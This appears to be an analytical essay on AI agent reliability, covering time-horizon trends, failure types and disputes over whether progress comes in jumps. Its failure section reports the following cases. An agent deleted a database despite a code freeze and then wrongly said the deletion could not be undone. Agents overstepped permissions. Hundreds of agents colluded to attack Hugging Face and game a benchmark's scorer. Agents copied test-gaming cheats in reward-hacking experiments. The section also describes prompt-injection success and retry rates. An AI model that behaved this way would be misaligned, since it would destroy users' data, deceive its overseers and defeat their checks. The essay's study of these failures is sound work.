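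Several changes over the past year suggest that agents' judgment lags but is still improving. METR's rating of models' evaluation designs rose from clearly below its bar to just above it. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried to automate his own job in February, and AI failed every task. By October, agents were meeting most of the rubric on a larger set of tasks, and Epoch had handed over part of its chart-making to them. The two sets of tasks differ, so comparing them doesn't measure a trend, but the results are hard to reconcile with the view that judgment had stopped improving.

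People inside OpenAI have noticed a change too, according to The Rundown AI. Those OpenAI interviewed said that humans came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. The interviewees still complained about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop".

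The main evidence for a lasting gap is Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew slowly between June and October. Yet success rates on longer tasks rose quickly over much the same period. Both can be true if most of the improvement was on long tasks.

We can't tell from OpenAI's four published success rates whether the gap is lasting or a lag. The table compares two fits to those rates, both using METR's kind of curve. The first has different slopes in March and October, while the second keeps the same slope and changes only the horizon.

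| | Slope changes | Slope stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in March | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 80% horizon in October | 16 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Success on a 15-minute task in March | 77% | 68% |
| Success on a 15-minute task in October | 81% | 87% |
| Further time needed to reach 99% on that task | 8 years | 16 months |

The last row assumes that the odds of success keep rising at the same pace. With a constant slope, the 80% horizon doubles about every three and a half months, almost exactly METR's latest rate, while with a changing slope it hardly changes. Yet the constant-slope curve is within 1.5 percentage points of all four success rates, well within the error expected from an AI classifier and a changing mix of tasks.

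Naam's finding of slow growth at 80% supports the first column, if the underlying estimates are sound. The second column fits METR's observation that horizons at different success rates have grown in parallel on its own tasks. Either way, an agent working alone on real research tasks seems to fail at least one in eight jobs that would take a person a quarter of an hour. An owner might want 99.9% reliability before letting it pay bills, and to reach that it would have to fail more than a hundred times less often. Paying an ordinary invoice is much simpler than most research, so agents may need less improvement to do that reliably, but probably not to handle a supplier's complaint that comes with the invoice.

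Success rates on short, real tasks would do more to settle the question than another record on long ones. If agents went from 85% to 95% on fifteen-minute jobs over the next year, with the same people assigning the same kind of work, a lag would be a much better explanation. If agents completed ever longer tasks but stayed at 85% on the short ones, the usual training would seem to be missing something. Epoch could run a similar test by giving each new generation of models the same tasks with the same rubric and checking whether the open-ended items improve as fast as the clearly defined ones.

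## How agents fail when they act in live settings

The arithmetic of nines treats failures as random, independent mistakes. Some failures in live settings are, but others happen because somebody has tricked the agent, or because the agent skilfully pursues an aim its owner never gave it. Better models may reduce these three kinds of failure at very different rates. The best-known trends mostly cover mistakes, because they come from tests without attackers.

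### Mistakes

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a production database during an ordinary programming job. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had spent nine days building the database of business contacts with the agent and had told it to freeze the code, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* ("When AI deletes your database"). The deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. The agent then told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion, although The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covers databases. Replit recovered the data. The instruction to freeze the code made a deletion less likely, but a permission setting could have made it impossible.

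Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three mistakes by agents inside the company that an automatic check stopped. One agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand containers and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress on hundreds of chips. A third had to set up read-only access to billing but chose a role with full administrative control.

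In each case the agent chose an action far broader than the job needed, at least once because its first attempt had failed. Such mistakes probably cluster. If an agent meets an obstacle on 2% of its steps and responds to 5% of those obstacles with an overly broad action, its average error rate is 0.1%. On a day when the bank's software keeps failing, the rate could reach 5%, fifty times the average.

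Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is one of the longest public trials of an agent doing a whole job. In the first phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, most of whom worked for Anthropic. The shop lost money. Staff talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

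The second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, ran for several months with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and added shops in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The agent had become much better at finding goods, pricing them at a profit and completing sales with honest customers.

Anthropic changed the agent's tools and instructions as well as the model, so we can't tell how much the newer models contributed. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and collect money before placing an order. One of the most effective changes was requiring it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Customers' behavior also changed, because they had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

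Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. The shopkeeper needed the chief executive's permission to treat customers leniently, and the chief executive agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Shared blind spots also limit voting among copies of one model.

Both agents remained naive. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such deals. The shopkeeper tried to hire a colleague as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also believed an unsupported story about a vote and announced that an employee was now chief executive. People had to intervene in situations like these. They also had to confirm purchases, because Anthropic never gave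 the shopkeeper access to a payment interface.

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them treat customers as friends. Errors with that cause would consistently favour the customer, so they would add up, whereas a clerk's random overpayments and underpayments partly cancel. Customers who notice the pattern can also cause the errors on purpose.

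### Manipulation

A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it can confuse the two. If a supplier's email, a web page or a shared document contains sentences that look like instructions, the model may follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never deals with the agent directly. An inbox agent reads mail from strangers, any of whom could try to make it forward confidential files or change a supplier's bank details.

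*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), from the security company Gray Swan AI, describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios covered coding, operating a computer and using other tools. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, including some against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

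Some newer models resist much better. Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each on the versions of Claude Code and Codex available in July 2026. Anthropic published these success rates for the attacks:

| Agent | No extra safeguards | With automatic review of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

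Both companies have released stronger models since, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to these attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The zero in the table is less reassuring than it looks because the testers tuned their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. A determined thief would tune them against the model the company uses. The sample was also small. Even an agent that withstands all 72 scenarios could still fail in as many as 4% of similar ones, at 95% confidence.

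An average success rate is also misleading when an attacker can try again. The attacker needs only one success, so the relevant measure is the attacker's pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts works. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of working and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through.

Repeated attacks on an agent are more likely to succeed than a single one, even though the attempts aren't independent. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the agent worked through a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Independent attempts would have reached 79% after only eight tries, so some attacks must have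 worked quickly while others hardly ever worked. The agent's environment made more difference than the safeguards did. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

Retrying is also cheap. Suppose a successful fraud brings in $20,000 and each message costs ten cents to send. The thief makes a profit as long as more than one message in 200,000 works. Cutting the success rate from 1% to 0.1% would barely discourage anyone, and the agent would have to resist more than 99.999% of messages before fraud became unprofitable. Thieves also target the tasks where the most money is at stake, whereas random errors occur regardless of the stakes. A message that works on one company's agent may also work on every other company's agent that uses the same model.

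An owner can make it harder for an attacker to retry by blocking a sender after one suspicious message, and can limit what a fooled agent can do. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that software check every action against the user's permissions. It found that GPT-5.6 had become better at resisting direct attacks, but that its security against indirect ones still depended on the permissions and controls around the model.

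### Wrong aims

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, in environments meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated anyway, on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked so they could trick it.

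The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible, though the benchmark's developers hadn't intended them to be. Many agents recognised that attacking an outside company was not part of their assignment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that acknowledged this in its reasoning and then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

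These agents divided up research, assigned one another work and reached milestones that METR thinks none could have reached alone, so they weren't failing for lack of skill. Their failures were connected, because they shared a plan and encouraged one another. A failure rate calculated from agents working separately would have given little warning that hundreds might go wrong together.

The evidence has limits, partly because most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, estimates in a summary that GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the roughly 1,300 transcripts they had. But according to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major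 AI companies.

It is also unclear how much the agents caused one another to misbehave. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only a small share used the board. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been unusually easy to influence.

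Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this kind of influence directly in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to get round the tests, and to stop and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore report the problem or submit correct code that failed the faulty test.

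Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All these agents used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid then varied the number of accepted cheats in the record and tried two other OpenAI models:

| Share of agents that cheated | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
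|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna agents cheated 44% of the time in teams but 7% of the time alone. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid showed that sentence to Luna agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. The agents appear to have taken it to mean that cheating was allowed, although their instructions still prohibited it.

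Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw those cheats in the record cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

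Cheating also carried over to a new problem. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The effect mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But every agent followed the rule on the networks' second problem.

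Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case in mathematics, where a platform automatically stored every proof its checker accepted, so agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent proofs instead.

The same can happen in office work. Suppose several agents share a company's payment records, and one splits a large payment in two to stay under its spending limit. If the software accepts both halves, other agents may read the record and do the same. Each payment could go to the right supplier for the right amount, so an accuracy test would not detect the workaround.

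### Why more capable agents can still pursue the wrong aim

A weak agent may behave well only because it can't work out how to cheat. Vaid notes that low rates of copying can reflect this difficulty rather than good alignment (a match between the agent's aims and what people want from it). The difficulty disappears as agents become more capable. Persistence helps an agent finish a long job, but it also helps the agent keep looking for a way round a rule. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think tighter security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

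Newer models sometimes behave better. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target it had permission to attack 48% of the time, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes simulations by independent evaluators in which Astra created fake identities and tried to attack the people who maintain open-source software.

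In Vaid's results, cheating also doesn't consistently rise or fall with capability. When no cheats were visible, the newer Luna cheated far more often than the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It understood the problem, so inability doesn't explain its honesty. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may be part of the reason. This honesty may not extend to other settings or other Claude models. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

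### How much people already leave to agents

Despite these failures, many people already let agents act without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people used Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to monitor the agent and step in when they see a problem, rather than check every action.

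The median agent turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its evidence comes mainly from programming, where mistakes are relatively easy to find and undo.

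Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents its customers had built. It estimated that 73% had some human involvement and that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Claude made these judgments and couldn't see any later checks. If its judgments are right, most agents work in conditions where mistakes can often be corrected, though about 8,000 actions in the sample were irreversible.

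Human involvement may offer less protection than those figures suggest. Claude Code users approve 97% of the actions it asks them about, according to Anthropic's report on auto mode. In a study for that report, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests, and only 13.6% stopped it. The share who stopped it fell from about 17% when the command came early in a session to about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

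The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check missed, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic sells the product, and developers protecting their own code might be more careful than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic made the check the default for many users in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

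Anthropic found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Companies may be more hesitant to let agents change their live systems. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on VentureBeat surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of respondents allowed some changes to live systems with only automated tests as a check, or planned to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. The share that expected to keep requiring human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

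The surveys are weak evidence that companies changed their minds. VentureBeat questioned a separate, self-selected group each month, with only 140 people in August. More of the August group had the final say on buying AI, although the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes also fell among people with that authority, from 88% to 61%. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same month. Companies seldom adopt software that fast, so the two groups probably differed in other ways. The 56% also combines the 32% who already allowed such changes with the 24% who were working towards them.

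Among surveyed organisations that test agents and other language-model features before release, 61% said that in the previous year at least one had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. The survey can't provide a failure rate because it doesn't give the number of releases. The result still suggests that passing tests doesn't remove the need to limit what an agent can do.

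### Which failures better models can fix

Ordinary mistakes provide the strongest evidence that steady improvement can be enough. The shop's results improved as Anthropic changed models, tools and procedures. Other mistakes became less harmful because software stopped them or someone could undo them. Neither improvement required a sudden gain in reliability.

An agent's total failure rate can't keep falling unless every kind of failure becomes rarer. Suppose an inbox agent fails on 1% of tasks through ordinary mistakes, 0.05% because someone tricks it and 0.02% because it pursues the wrong aim. If developers halve the rate of mistakes every year but change nothing else, the total falls from 1.07% to about 0.1% in five years, then levels off just above 0.07%, or about three nines of reliability. The remaining failures would have causes that developers hadn't addressed, but the plateau could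 look like a limit of language models.

To correct wrong aims, developers need to train agents in what to do when they can't complete a task honestly, and to keep records that don't present unchecked work as a success. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team before the system accepts anything. Developers could introduce these changes gradually. Claude Opus 5.5's results suggest that current methods can already produce a model that resists the temptation to complete a task dishonestly, though they don't show how it would behave in an office.

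Manipulation is harder to reduce by steady improvement, because attackers adapt. Better models and automatic checks have lowered the success rates of known attacks, but the rate can rise again when someone finds a new attack, even if the agent hasn't changed. A good record against last year's attacks therefore doesn't show that an agent will be as reliable against new ones. Payment limits and independent confirmation of new bank details still work when the model is fooled, so they are a better basis for letting an agent handle money unsupervised.

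## Whether progress so far has come in jumps

Close observers disagree about whether agents have improved steadily or in jumps, partly because the same improvement can look smooth on one chart and abrupt on another. If progress has been steady, an owner whose agent still falls short can use the past pace to estimate roughly how long to wait for a better one, but if it has come in jumps, the next could come next month or not for years.

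### How steady progress can look sudden

On long jobs, compounding errors turn steady improvement at each step into a sharp rise in the success rate. If developers keep halving the rate of uncorrected errors per step, starting from 1%, the agent's success rate on a 1,000-step job rises from almost zero to 0.7%, then 8%, 29%, 54% and 73%.

For any long job of this kind, the success rate rises from 10% to 90% when the error rate falls by a factor of

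ln(0.1) / ln(0.9) ≈ 22

That is about four and a half halvings of the error rate, however long the job is. If the error rate halves each time METR's time horizon doubles, the climb takes about 19 months at the pace since 2023. The same climb happens later for longer jobs.

The average score on a benchmark that mixes short and long jobs doesn't show these climbs, because they happen at different times for different jobs. If job lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each halving of the error rate adds about the same amount to the average score. When the error rate halves at regular intervals, the benchmark score therefore rises steadily, even though the success rate on the one job the owner cares about rises in something close to a jump.

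METR's data suggest that agents switch fairly sharply from failing to passing individual tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI attempted a task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. If attempts were independent, a curve like METR's would predict about 60%. So an agent is more likely to go from nearly always failing a task to nearly always passing it than the gentle slope of the average curve implies.

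### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about this effect before agents were very useful. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it, larger models had it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example was arithmetic with numbers of a few digits. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

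Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had produced most of the jumps. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases came from two all-or-nothing measures. If an answer has four digits and the model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴. Raising p from 50% to 80% to 95% therefore raises the share of fully correct answers from 6% to 41% to 81%. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its score rose smoothly with model size. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsher measure.

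Later work partly supports both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models' task performance with how well they predict text, which improves smoothly during training. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their text prediction passed a certain level, even under scoring that gave partial credit, so harsh scoring doesn't explain every jump. But *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) showed that researchers can predict some jumps. Extra training on a task makes the jump appear in weaker models, which in some cases let the researchers predict whether models trained with up to four times the computing power would have the ability.

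The critics' argument matters more for predicting agents' progress than for using agents. An owner can use a partial-credit score to see that an agent is getting close to reliable. But a payment fails if one digit of the account number is wrong, so all-or-nothing scoring is the right measure for paying bills. An agent can therefore become useful suddenly even though its underlying skill grew smoothly.

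### Reasoning models

The reasoning models of late 2024 are the strongest candidate for a real jump. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford credits OpenAI's o1 and o3 with "introducing a new paradigm of thinking prior to answering" and regards most other releases since GPT-4 as incremental. Experiments by Sinha and colleagues support this, since reasoning models could add up far longer lists of numbers than other models could.

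On a broad index of benchmarks, though, the change looks like a steeper slope rather than a jump. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason, and it describes the rise since then as linear. By its figures, o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024 and o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025. That is 4.4 points in four months, or about 13 a year, which is close to the overall rate of 14.

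The progress from o1 to o3 felt like a jump because OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, the same month it released o1. Dating o3 from the demonstration makes four months of progress seem to have happened within weeks. Wildeford adds that the eventual release was underwhelming given the expectations the demonstration had raised.

The date of the bend is also uncertain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. It found a smaller, 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October. If the April date is right, something other than reasoning models started the acceleration. Either way, a new method doesn't have to produce a jump in results. Developers kept putting more computing power into reasoning and released a new model every few months, which would spread the benefits of reasoning over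 a year or more.

### Bigger training runs without bigger leaps

Large investments in 2025 had not produced a jump by August. Companies had scaled up reinforcement learning enormously, and several had finished training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had seen reasonable arguments that the best agents would have 50% horizons of about eight hours by that month, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

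Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. He thought the data also fitted a one-time bump from o3, after which growth returned to nearly its old rate. A bump would put agents ahead of the old trend by a fixed amount, whereas their lead would keep growing if the trend itself had become faster.

### Coding agents in the winter of 2025 to 2026

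The next possible jump came in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra points to agents that had written a web browser or a C compiler, or moved a giant game to a new platform, all jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The agents did these jobs "not perfectly, but better than most people expected", and better than their measured horizons suggested.

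METR put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, against about five for Opus 4.5, which came out two and a half months earlier. If Opus 4.6 had only kept up with one of METR's trends, its horizon would have been:

| Doubling time | Expected horizon for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 6.5 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 7.5 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 9 hours |

All three figures fall inside METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The true horizon could be barely longer than METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 or 13 times as long, so the measurement is compatible with a jump but is not good evidence of one.

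The old trend alone can't account for Opus 4.6. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of February 2025, a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. With a doubling every seven months, the best model a year later would have had a horizon of about three hours, well below the interval for Opus 4.6. The old trend plus Greenblatt's bump can just about account for the result, since going from o3's two hours to the bottom of the interval requires a doubling every seven months. The central estimate of 12 hours favours lasting faster growth, because reaching it from two hours requires a doubling every four months.

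Comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable than these intervals suggest, because both models attempted largely the same tasks. If METR has misjudged the length of a task, the error affects both. Few people would doubt that Opus 4.6 was the better agent, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

The size of the gap has also changed with the analysis. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours. METR (2026) then corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had produced part of the apparent leap. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less. Joel Becker, a member of METR's technical staff, said in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* that the team was "increasingly nervous about the measurements" it was publishing.

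The results for OpenAI's models from the same winter make a general leap less likely. METR gave GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a 50% horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes and an 80% horizon of 55 minutes. For GPT-5.3-Codex, released in the same month as Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was 6 hours 30 minutes and the 80% horizon was 47 minutes. If coding agents in general had crossed a threshold, the horizons of OpenAI's models should have risen too.

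The 80% horizons matter more to someone who wants a dependable agent, and Opus 4.6's, at 1 hour 10 minutes, was only about a quarter longer than GPT-5.2's. That comparison is also imperfect. METR warns that because it fits the whole curve with two numbers, an agent's estimated 80% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at the hardest tasks, even if it does no worse on easier ones.

The programmers who noticed a change may still have been right. Many of them were trying agents on similar jobs, such as adding a feature to an existing program. If steady progress sharply raised agents' success rates on those jobs over the same few months, many people would have found at about the same time that agents had started to work.

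### A yardstick with a flat stretch

A jump on METR's chart can also come from the way human time measures difficulty. METR's method assumes that tasks get harder for AI in proportion to the logarithm of the time they take people. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and let the data determine the relationship. They gave each AI an ability α and each task a difficulty θ, so that

p(success) = σ(α − βθ)

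where σ is the S-shaped function in METR's own formula and β is the same for every AI. They then fitted a flexible curve, f, that converts a task's human time into its average difficulty. Ignoring the spread of difficulty among tasks of the same length, an AI's 50% horizon h is the time at which

f(log h) = α / β

The flatter f is, the less extra ability an AI needs to lengthen its horizon. The fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot in that range. Elsewhere, f is close to a straight line.

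Suppose, with invented numbers, that two-minute tasks have a difficulty of 10, half-hour tasks 10.2 and five-hour tasks 12. An AI that improves from 10 to 10.2 lengthens its horizon fifteenfold, which looks like a breakthrough. To lengthen it another tenfold, the AI has to improve by 1.8, nine times as much, and this would look like a slowdown on the chart.

The flat stretch mainly affects six AIs from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons METR had estimated at between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The new curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's curves did on all twelve measures Nguyen and Fithian tried. For the strongest AIs, however, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch can't explain the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

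The reanalysis is consistent with continuous progress. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each AI's ability directly instead of converting it to hours, and after rescaling, the points lay almost exactly on METR's published trend. They don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. Their fit doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't impose the straight line.

They also warn that METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and nothing guarantees that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond that. If week-long and month-long tasks turned out to be about equally hard for AI, some future model would seem to leap from one to the other. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's results and found that they described the past equally well but gave very different forecasts.

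### Whether the pace has changed

Progress can speed up without a jump. Suppose that a model's score rises by b points a year until some date t₀, and that afterwards

score = a + b·t + J + c·(t − t₀)

Here J is a jump, which raises the score once, and c is an acceleration, which adds a little more every year. If an owner is four years away from a good enough agent, a jump worth one year of progress cuts the wait to three years. Doubling the pace instead cuts the wait to two years, without any sudden change.

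The most detailed evidence of acceleration comes from one company, Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

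The estimate rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. It changes a good deal with the choice of models and method:

| Analysis | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR says the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

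Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence can be interpreted in several ways. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises the redactions.

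A jump could explain part of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the results for Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise keeping its old pace. Scores for unreleased models, which METR included, don't fit that explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with both a jump and a change of slope at Mythos, and found that this matched the data quite well if the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. There are too few models, and the error bars are too large, to tell how much of the gain came from the jump and how much from the steeper slope. dprkay also allows that the whole pattern could be noise.

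### Why Anthropic sped up

METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Non-AI factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

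nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that the blogger started that year and still adds to, proposes a less dramatic cause. The 2024 acceleration in Epoch's index came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's showed no such break until late 2025, when their slope roughly doubled too. On this account each company sped up once, when large-scale training in reasoning began to pay off, and Anthropic simply got there later. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration across the industry, the leading edge should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't.

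The combined revenue of AI companies can grow faster when a faster-growing company overtakes the leader, even if each company's growth rate stays the same. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts ten times as large as another and grows 3.5-fold a year while the smaller one grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

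nostalgebraist's account has a weakness, which is that Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about eight months before its own break. The delay makes sense only if the gains came from training on a much larger scale than that first model received. METR had access to data that could settle this, but Anthropic redacted it. One Anthropic researcher whom METR quotes preferred an explanation that didn't involve AI, and Anthropic redacted that as well.

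Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind, unlike Anthropic, found no significant speed-up from AI, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed an above-trend score for Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and investment. Six weeks later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. Google DeepMind and Anthropic use different indices, so their reports don't strictly contradict each other. Together with METR's figure of 1.4, the reports suggest that the industry has sped up less than Anthropic has.

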